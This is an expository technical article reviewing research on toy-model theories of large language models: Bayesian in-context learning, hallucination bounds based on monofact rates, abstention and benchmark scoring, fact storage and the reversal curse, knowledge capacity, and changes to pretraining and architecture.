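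The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. Google's best PaLM model fell as low as 31%. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell to about 50% at most, as if the examples had cancelled their prior knowledge without replacing it. Larger models also did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task.

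The simple Bayesian account has trouble explaining the effect of model size. As Wei and colleagues point out, larger models presumably have stronger prior knowledge, so examples in the prompt should change their predictions less. A defender can reply that larger models come closer to computing the true posterior, but the theory didn't predict this.

Google's Flan-PaLM models, PaLM models fine-tuned to follow instructions, did better with "foo" and "bar" as labels but could not score below chance with flipped labels. In Bayesian terms, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the prior for ordinary labelling, so conclusions about base models may not apply to assistants.

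*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the usual ones, averaging over 100 sets of examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that Bayesian learning would produce adaptation to flipped or meaningless labels. Both observations are consistent with a Bayesian predictor, because the theory doesn't specify how strong the prior is. These experiments show that LLMs weigh examples against prior knowledge, but they can't show that LLMs follow Bayes' rule in doing so.

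### A test that works for any prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that does not require knowing the prior. It uses data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses or the results of patients in a drug trial.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in two of three tosses. A Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely predicts that the next toss will land heads with probability (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6. The Bayesian then simulates the fourth toss using that probability, adds the result to the data and predicts the fifth.

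- With probability 0.6 the invented toss is heads, and the forecast becomes 4/6.
- With probability 0.4 it is tails, and the forecast becomes 3/6.

The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. Invented data contain no information, so on average they shouldn't change a forecast. This is the martingale property, and it holds for this kind of data whatever the prior.

Falck and colleagues gave LLMs a list of observations, let them generate many continuations and checked whether the average drifted. The models were Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

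| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | mostly passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of three coins |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | failures more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | all models tested failed clearly except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptom and disease records, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

They also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate. The spread of a Bayesian's estimates shrinks at a known rate as coin tosses accumulate. The spread of Llama 2-7B's and GPT-3.5's estimates shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

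Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, and they are right about exact inference on this kind of data. They accept that a general-purpose model could only approximate it, and they kept the continuations short for that reason. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each step, it would make at least one error in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Failures on the longer coin-toss continuations could therefore come from small errors that accumulate. This explanation is weaker for the bell-curve failures, which were clear at 50 steps. On coin tosses, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be part of the reason, but base models failed on the bell-curve data too.

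A Bayesian can also fail the test by assuming that order matters. In the two-token chain that repeats its last token with probability 0.85, the token after an A is A with probability 0.85, but the one after that is A with probability 0.745. A perfect predictor of this chain would therefore not have the martingale property. Order matters in most text too, so an LLM may give some weight to the possibility that a list of coin tosses has a pattern. It also matters in the toy model that Xie and colleagues used to frame their theory. The test refutes the claim that LLMs treat such lists as independent draws, which matters to anyone who wants to use an LLM to fill in missing patients in a trial. It is weaker evidence against hidden-concept inference in general.

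### Predicting HMMs in a prompt

Testing LLMs on data in which order matters avoids this problem. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 HMM settings with 2 to 64 hidden states. For each setting, they generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens and asked the models to predict the next token after contexts of different lengths. Their benchmark was the Viterbi algorithm, which uses the HMM's true parameters to find the most probable sequence of hidden states.

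The LLMs came close to the benchmark when the HMM had low entropy and its hidden state mixed quickly, meaning the state's influence soon faded. This influence halved at every step in the fastest-mixing settings and took about 69 steps to halve in the slowest. With slow mixing or high entropy, the LLMs needed much longer contexts or never reached the benchmark. The number of hidden states made no difference when entropy was the same.

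These results are impressive, but the easy cases are weak evidence that an LLM infers hidden states. Dai and colleagues show that when mixing is fast, a predictor that knows the true parameters and looks at only the latest token does almost as well as Viterbi. An LLM could therefore do well in these cases by counting which tokens follow which. In their main example, though, Qwen2.5-7B beat all the n-gram predictors, as well as Baum-Welch, the standard method for fitting an HMM to data.

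They then tested the LLM on real animal behaviour. After seeing more than 1,000 trials, it predicted the left-or-right choices of seven mice with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for an HMM-based model that neuroscientists had designed for the task. When it predicted the behaviour of rats that had to learn changing reward probabilities, a longer context barely helped, and the LLM did much worse than a specialised model.

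### Recognising old tasks and learning new ones

An LLM's training data almost certainly doesn't include these particular HMMs, yet GINC transformers failed on concepts missing from their training data. The simplest explanation is that GINC has only five concepts.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) makes this explanation precise by comparing transformers with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the task comes from the training set, while the generalising predictor allows for every task that the source of the training tasks could have produced.

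Suppose training included only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and a prompt lists ten draws, five of them red. Under the memorising predictor, the 20% urn is much more likely, and the next ball has a 24% chance of being red. The generalising predictor estimates the share of red balls from the draws as (5 + 1)/(10 + 2), which gives a 50% chance. Both predictors use Bayes' rule, with different priors.

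Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers to predict draws from urns, fit linear relationships and classify items. The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising predictor when trained on many. GINC has five concepts, which puts it at the memorising end.

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of synthetic sequences, each from a new random source. The model saw no human language in training, but it learned to predict Wikipedia articles when given them as context. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the value for random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes, depending on the language. The researchers chose the settings of the random sources by how well the resulting models predicted natural language,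 so real text did influence the design. Even so, the result shows that in-context learning can do more than select among tasks from training. It doesn't refute the Bayesian account, because a sufficiently broad prior covers sources that never appeared in training.

### Inference with limited resources

A broad prior helps with new tasks but not with the failures that Falck and colleagues found. Defenders of the account can attribute those failures to limited resources. Wurgaft and colleagues model a transformer as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that change during pretraining. Each predictor's weight increases with how well it fits the training data and decreases with its complexity. The memorising predictor becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows because it must store them all.

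With three adjustable parameters, their formula predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they didn't use to fit it. Such specific predictions make the formula much easier to refute than the general claim that in-context learning is "approximately Bayesian", which is compatible with any error. An average of two Bayesian predictors, with weights fixed before the prompt, will usually fail the martingale test even though each predictor alone would pass. Failing that test therefore doesn't rule out Bayesian inference inside the model. But the experiments used small transformers and artificial tasks, so they don't show that the failures of GPT-4 or Llama 2 have this cause.

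Bigelow and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to LLMs in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They varied the number of examples and steered the models' internal vectors, then fitted a belief-updating formula to the resulting behaviour. In the formula, examples add evidence for a concept and steering changes its prior. The formula predicted behaviour well, including the S-shaped curves that appear when many examples gradually favour one concept. Many theories would produce an S-shaped curve, so that match is weak evidence. The formula's prediction that the two effects add up on a logarithmic scale is more distinctive. In the earlier example, steering that made the right concept 16 times more likely at the start would reduce the number of examples needed by exactly two, since each example contributes a factor of four.

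This line of work supports a weaker claim than the one Xie and colleagues began with. An LLM's answers often change with the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule predicts, but researchers have to estimate the prior and the rate of updating from the LLM's answers rather than derive them from its training text.

### In-context learning that fades

Wurgaft and colleagues' account also covers the surprising toy result that in-context learning can appear during training and then disappear. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used the handwritten-character task from Chan and colleagues' earlier work. The context always contained the right label, but each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise it instead.

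To see which strategy the model was using, they gave it prompts with new labels, which it could work out only from the context. Accuracy on these prompts rose and then slowly fell towards chance, while the training loss kept falling. The earlier work had missed this because it stopped training after 500,000 steps, while some of the new runs lasted 50 million.

Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Having more kinds of character delayed it, as did making some much more common than others. A penalty on large parameters seemed to stop the decline over the period tested, but the model then memorised little. Singh and colleagues suggest that the two strategies compete for space in the network's internal vectors.

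Later theories explain why copying from context should come first. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that models favour the generalising predictor early in training because it is simpler, and the memorising one later because it fits the training tasks better. They predict that the time until memorisation takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It shows that a rough approximation to the memorising solution is almost the same as the generalising solution, so a model passes close to the generalising solution on its way to memorising. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) adds that in-context learning should fade only if it ends up less accurate than memory. In-context learning never faded in one of the paper's experiments, where every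 context was relevant.

Singh and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had documented this in an LLM. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found a narrow version of it in real pretraining. They used saved checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of models trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random vectors, then used a probe to test whether the model still represented the first as a noun and the second as an adjective. A reader can tell which is which in "the gluck is wug" from position alone. The probe's accuracy peaked early in training and then fell to chance. They report the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B.

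They also tested sentences with the words swapped, such as "The happy is dog". As training went on, the models increasingly classified words by identity instead of position, as the toy model would suggest. The advantage of using context faded more slowly for ordinary words than for random vectors.

This is evidence of fading in real models, but not of the kind that would worry most developers. The probe measures what a model's vectors contain, not what the model writes, and guessing the part of speech of an unknown word is very different from learning a task from examples. The result with random vectors may also have a simpler explanation. As training shapes the vectors of real words, random vectors may resemble them less, so the model might fail on random vectors even if it could still use context.

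LLMs trained on trillions of tokens still learn from examples in the prompt, so general few-shot learning doesn't appear to fade in practice. The toy models predict roughly this for text with a huge variety of tasks, many of them too rare to memorise. Few-shot learning could still fade with longer training. Pythia and OLMo have public checkpoints from throughout their training, so researchers could run the "foo" and "bar" prompts on each one and see whether accuracy ever starts to fall while the loss is still improving.

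## Following predictions about stored facts and hallucination as models change

Like some of the flipped-label results, the best-known theoretical prediction about hallucination applies to base models but not to assistants. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated base model must make up facts at a minimum rate. Calculating that rate mostly involves counting facts in the training text, whereas using Johnson and Huo's tipping formula requires access to a model's internal vectors.

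### A minimum rate from facts seen once

In the toy model, each training document is true and states at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule links one to another. What a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday is an arbitrary fact, but 17 being less than 252 is not, because a language model can learn the rule. After training, the language model generates statements without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the share that are false.

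Calibration here applies to whole statements. If the model is calibrated, then for all the statements to which it gives roughly the same probability, their total probability equals their total frequency in real text. The argument then has three steps.

1. Remove one training statement at random and look for its fact among the rest. The search fails exactly when the fact appeared only once. So the chance that the next statement from the same source contains a new fact is about equal to the share of training statements whose fact appears once. This share is the monofact rate, and the method is called Good–Turing estimation.
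2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. It therefore writes them at about the monofact rate.
3. The unseen statements are a few truths among a vast number of falsehoods, and nothing in the training text tells them apart. So nearly all the unseen statements that the model writes are false.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

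hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n),

where M is the monofact rate, C is the miscalibration (between 0 and 1), r is the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n is the number of training statements.

Suppose a model trains on a million statements about lunches, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch that no other statement mentions, so M is 20%. If there are a million false lunches for every true one and δ is 0.01, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model must then make up at least 19% of the lunches it describes. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum drops to about 4%.

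The formula gives no useful bound for birthdays, which have only 364 wrong answers for each right one. The third term is then 0.82, which makes the minimum error rate negative. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for questions and answers that handles this case. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, this version gives a minimum error rate of about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million.

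Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated program that repeats random training facts and, with probability equal to the monofact rate, picks a random unseen statement instead. The program is useless as a language model, but it hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum without further assumptions.

Early chatbots often invented books and articles, a famous kind of hallucination that does not fit the theory well. Most real references appear many times on the web, so their monofact rate should be low. This doesn't contradict the theory, because it sets only a minimum hallucination rate and models can make mistakes for other reasons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store so many references.

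### Varying the monofact rate in small models

A theorem can't fail when its assumptions hold, so it is more useful to test whether trained models stay near the minimum. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) started with bigram models, each trained on 10,000 film records. A record lists an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and the model predicts each entry from the one before. They varied the monofact rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As it increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

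The effect is in the predicted direction, but its size is only half the monofact rate. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not test it strictly, because the size of each effect varied a lot between models.

They then miscalibrated models on purpose. When they counted about 6% of the training records twice, the bigram models' hallucination rate fell by half in some cases, even though the monofact rate stayed the same. The models became overconfident about the repeated records and wrote unseen combinations less often.

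The same technique had mixed results in transformers. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end made hallucination worse, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. The GPT-2 results are more relevant to current LLMs, nearly all of which share its decoder-only design, whereas T5 has a separate part for reading its input. The theory doesn't explain why timing matters, because miscalibration lowers the minimum possible hallucination rate without guaranteeing that a model's actual rate will fall.

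The assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods is also too strong for science, where some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a "frontier" of plausible candidates to the theory. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates candidates from this frontier makes, on average, one discovery per hallucination. If the chance is 10%, it makes one per nine hallucinations.

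The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 12 and about 20 billion parameters, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They tested the models on formulas added to a materials database after the training snapshot. Models trained on more monofacts found more of these formulas. On unseen formulas from the same snapshot as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together, as the theory predicts. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration got worse as the monofact rate rose, and discoveries no longer increased.

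This supports the theory in much larger models than GPT-2, but with a looser definition of a monofact. In the materials experiment, a monofact is a set of chemical elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurs in only one training example, rather than a formula that occurs once. Training sets with more monofacts usually contain more combinations of elements, which could explain the result without Good–Turing estimation. Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 in 10,000 examples, and discoveries still increased with the monofact rate.

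### Why the bound allows a model that abstains

None of these models could answer "I don't know". A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does a program that looks up answers in a database and declines to answer when it finds none. Kalai and colleagues use examples like these to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

The formula's miscalibration term already allows for this. "I don't know" rarely appears in ordinary text, so a model that outputs it often matches ordinary text poorly. In the lunch example, a model could move the 20% of probability on unseen lunches to "I don't know". Its miscalibration would then be about 0.2, and the minimum would fall to zero.

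Pretraining works against such a change. If rescaling the probabilities of the model's more confident statements would improve calibration, it would also lower the loss, so a well-trained base model should already be close to calibrated in this respect. Fine-tuning optimizes for other objectives. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

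Assistants could therefore abstain, but they often guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

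p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure:

| Threshold stated in the question | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

Changing the training reward does change behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives Qwen3-8B one point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the model learned to abstain on 55% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. It answered about 18% of all questions correctly and 27% wrongly, whereas the original model got more than 70% wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large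 Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

### Guessing rates from 4% to 59%

The leading assistants differ greatly in how often they guess when they can't give the right answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The table's November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and its October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

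| Model | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

A rate of 59% means that a model gave false answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not 59% of all questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It answered 56% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on 88% of the other 44%, or about 39% of all questions.

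Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, shows how little these rates depend on what a model knows. It answered 55% of the questions correctly by Artificial Analysis' count, almost the same as before, but its hallucination rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It got about 22% of all questions wrong instead of 39%, apparently because it declined to answer more often. OpenAI's rate also fell, from 92% for an earlier model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

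A low hallucination rate isn't a sign of knowledge either, because a model can get one by refusing to answer nearly everything. At one point the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

The rate of 4% shows that assistants can abstain. The figures also fit the argument about grading, since AA-Omniscience's main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals. But nobody has shown that such scoring caused any of the drops.

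These figures can't test the monofact bound, which applies to base models, not to fine-tuned assistants like these. The bound concerns the share of all statements that are false, while the benchmark's rate leaves out correct answers. A test would also need the monofact rate of the training text and the model's miscalibration, and neither is available for these models.

OLMo would be a better subject, because its training text is public. Researchers could count how often that text gives each person's birthday, then ask the base model and its fine-tuned version for the same birthdays. If the theory is useful, the base model's error rate should be at or above the predicted minimum, after a correction for miscalibration. The fine-tuned version could go below that minimum by declining to answer.

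### Facts that a model stores but can't retrieve

The bound treats a fact as either seen or unseen. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found that a model can see a fact hundreds of times, reproduce it word for word, and still be unable to answer a question about it.

Each biography had six sentences, covering birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a GPT-2-style model on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of …?", and tested it on the other half. The model had been trained on the test people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

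The model answered about 10% of the test questions correctly when each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, and about 97% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. More fine-tuning did not fix the low accuracy of the model trained on single biographies.

Probes suggested why. A model trained on text that never varies can predict the employer from all the words before it, including the university and the degree, so it never has to link the employer to the name alone. When the text varies, only the name reliably comes before the employer. The probe could read the employer from the model's internal vector at the name if the model had trained on varied text, but mostly couldn't if it hadn't.

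Varying the biographies of some people also improved accuracy for others. When the training data included a separate group of "celebrities" with many biographies each, accuracy for people with a single biography rose from about 4% to 87%. The web describes famous people in many ways, so an LLM may learn from those descriptions to attach facts to names. The failure in the first experiment may therefore be much milder in practice than the 10% figure suggests.

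### Facts that work in only one direction

Varying the wording of biographies does not help a model name a person from their attributes. In their paper on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li gave a model all of a person's attributes and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero, even after fine-tuning on the same kind of question about other people. It improved only when the pretraining biographies put the name after the attributes.

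The order of words in the training text explains this. Training a model on "James Frida Zhu was born in Shanghai" adjusts its parameters to make "Shanghai" more likely after the name. Nothing in that step makes the name more likely after "Shanghai".

The toy did not predict this failure in advance. Berglund, Tong and colleagues had already reported it in real models in *The Reversal Curse*, posted in September 2023, a few days before Allen-Zhu and Li's paper. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 produced the name from the description about 97% of the time, but it almost always failed to produce the description from the name.

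GPT-4 also showed this failure on facts it had learned in pretraining. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named and asked for their famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented facts, since the web has much more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother. But the two papers together are good evidence, because they independently found the same failure in small models trained from scratch and in large ones trained on real text.

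Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, weaken the prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li found that chains of thought did not help their models find a name. A large reasoning model can list likely people, recall each one's mother and check for a match, which uses only the forward direction. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLMs in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and found that reversed questions still caused a disproportionate share of failures to recall stored facts. Letting the models reason first corrected a substantial part of those failures.

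Both results make sense if reasoning works by trying candidates. A model can try a few hundred actors, but the toy setting has 100,000 equally obscure people and no clue to narrow them down. The prediction should therefore hold best for obscure people. Models probably still store facts in only one direction, but a model that can search its own memory may still find the answer.

### How many bits a parameter holds

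In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used the biographies to measure how much a model can store. The attributes are random, so their information content can be calculated exactly. For example, specifying one of 200 birthplaces takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A model has stored none of those bits if it gives the right birthplace a probability of 1/200, 6.6 bits if it gives it 1/2, and all 7.6 if it is certain. A person's attributes add up to about 48 bits.

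They trained GPT-2-style models of many sizes on facts about up to 20 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, largely regardless of their depth and width. At that rate, storing the attributes of 10 million people takes about 240 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

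Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* They trained GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement over random guessing must come from memory. With 2,048 possible tokens, each one carries 11 bits. As the researchers added more strings, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at a limit proportional to its number of parameters.

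The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit a model memorised about its training strings, in whatever form it stored them. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences and recognise the same fact in different wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's result also depends on how often each fact appears, while Morris and colleagues trained models until they could store no more. The higher figure is closer to a limit on raw storage, and the lower one is closer to the amount of usable knowledge a model has after seeing each fact many times.

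Neither experiment measured an LLM trained on ordinary text, which mixes facts with patterns that a model can compress. They still allow a rough check of Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because they lack capacity. Suppose there are 100 million references worth knowing and each takes 100 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill a model with 5 billion parameters but only 1% of a model with 500 billion. A lack of capacity could therefore explain invented references in small models, but is unlikely to explain them in the largest. Too little repetition is a more likely cause there, since few articles are mentioned anywhere near 100 times. This remains uncertain because the biography experiments used small models, and larger models may need fewer repetitions to store a fact.

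## Changing real training as a toy advises

The biography experiments came with advice for developers to describe each fact in several different ways. Applying such advice in real training is the most demanding check on a toy model, because researchers have to use the toy to decide beforehand which change will matter, in which direction and, ideally, by how much. Researchers who only observe a real model can choose which of its features to compare with the toy. If the toy leaves out something important, the change may have no effect.

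Successful results need controls too, because training changes often help for reasons unrelated to the theory behind them. A good control is a similar change that should not help if the toy model is right.

### Brackets before English

If a formal language shares useful structure with English, a network that trains on it briefly should then need less English text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four formal languages. Three consist of brackets that must all close. 1-Dyck has one kind of bracket. k-Dyck has 64 kinds, which must nest properly. k-Shuffle Dyck also has 64 kinds, but pairs may cross. The fourth language, ww, repeats a string exactly.

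They expected the best language to have hierarchical structure and to be definable in C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs transformers can always carry out. A C-RASP program can check 1-Dyck or k-Shuffle Dyck by counting the open brackets of each kind, but it cannot check k-Dyck, because that requires remembering the order in which the brackets opened.

The main experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. After the first stage, it trained for 10,000 steps on about 665 million tokens of C4, a collection of web pages. The first stage lasted 500 steps (about 33 million tokens) for the controls, while the formal languages used whichever length worked best.

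| First stage | Example | Final loss on C4 | Steps of C4 that one first-stage step replaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | 3.741 | 7.2 |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | 3.743 | 3.6 |
| More C4 | web text | 3.754 | 6.7 |
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | 3.760 | 3.0 |
| None | | 3.780 | |
| ww | 123123 | 3.792 | −0.3 |
| Random integers | | 3.798 | −6.0 |
| Random binary digits | | 3.810 | −6.6 |

The uncertainty in each loss is about 0.015. Random strings made the model worse, so whether a first stage helps depends on its content. Hu and colleagues also generated three imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that matched its statistics for single tokens, pairs or triples but ignored the bracket rule. All three helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck itself.

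The results support the first condition better than the second. 1-Dyck meets both conditions, yet k-Dyck, which fails the second, gave a lower loss. Vocabulary size confounds this comparison, because 1-Dyck has only two tokens and k-Dyck has 128. The main advantage of k-Shuffle Dyck over k-Dyck was that it needed 500 steps rather than about 1,000, and longer first stages did harm.

Hu and colleagues also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for k-Shuffle Dyck, then trained the model on C4 and ablated the other half. The model did much better than when they ablated a random half, so the heads that learned brackets were still important for English.

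After a first stage of k-Shuffle Dyck, a larger model, with a billion parameters, reached its usual final loss in 1.10 billion tokens instead of the 1.63 billion needed with no first stage, a saving of 33%. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives about 31% for k-Shuffle Dyck and 28% for a first stage of ordinary C4, so most of the benefit was available without any formal language. Some of the benefit may come from raising the learning rate gradually twice instead of once, although random strings had the same schedule and still did harm.

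The saving also applies only to the start of training, since 1.63 billion tokens is about half a percent of what Pythia models are normally trained on. Accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones rose only from 71.0% to 71.8%, which is within the margin of error, although training on structure might be expected to improve it.

### Music does as well as grammar

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of sources for the first stage of training. They trained a model with the GPT-2-small architecture on one source, reset its token vectors, and then trained it on equal amounts of English, Dutch and Chinese. The sources included piano music, protein sequences, random numbers, cellular automata (rows of cells that update according to a local rule), and a PCFG whose rules came from parse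 trees of Wall Street Journal sentences.

The grammar and the music improved loss by almost the same amount. A cellular automaton with 16 states improved it somewhat less, and proteins and random numbers helped a little. With the best sources, the model reached the baseline's final loss using about 60% as many tokens as the baseline, counting the first stage. Giving the grammar's words Zipf-like frequencies made no difference.

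Despite the lower loss, none of the non-language sources clearly changed the average score on language tests, and even on tests of syntax none raised scores by more than two percentage points. A first stage of English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than any of them and raised average scores by about one point.

Two of these results conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, who found that random strings hurt and that brackets worked slightly better than real text. The length of the first stage may explain the second conflict. Hu and colleagues gave their model only 500 extra steps of real text, whereas Veitsman and colleagues trained on each source until the model stopped improving. More real text should keep helping long after training on more brackets starts to do harm.

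The most important result for the toy models is that a grammar taken from real English had no advantage over piano pieces. A cellular automaton has no parse tree, so hierarchy in the data, which Rohweder and colleagues consider essential for several mechanisms, is not necessary for this benefit. Training a network to predict many kinds of structured sequence seems to give it a better starting point.

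Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a model only on random synthetic languages. Each language came from a random network of 8 to 32 interacting units, some of which changed only every few steps and so carried information over long distances. With its parameters frozen, the model compressed source code, piano music, speech, proteins, DNA and molecular formulas better than gzip and PPMd, two general-purpose compression programs. Even with a million bytes of context, it predicted Wikipedia text less well than LLMs trained on trillions of tokens.

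This was a test of in-context learning and did not change how anyone trains on real text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest mixing real text with their synthetic sequences as a next step. They also showed that their source can match real text on word frequencies and long-range dependence, but they chose the settings for that comparison separately from the training settings, so the match doesn't show which statistics made the transfer possible.

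### Canon layers

The strongest evidence for a toy's advice comes from a change to the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, a position can get information from the previous word only through attention. The induction circuit, for example, needs a head in its first layer just to do this. A Canon layer supplies the information directly, by adding a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and the three before it:

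h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3).

Here h_t is the vector at position t, and each w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of the vector. Putting these layers at four points in every transformer block increases the parameter count by at most 0.15%. Earlier designs also used this kind of short-range mixing, but in fewer places.

Allen-Zhu chose the design of Canon layers using five synthetic tasks and models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In one task, the model sees links such as A→D, D→B and B→C in scrambled order and must name the item a given number of steps from A without writing out the steps in between. The others test reasoning over branching relationships, storage of invented biographies, arithmetic on small numbers, and grammar. Canon layers let transformers follow chains two to four times as long and improved reasoning over branches by about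 30%.

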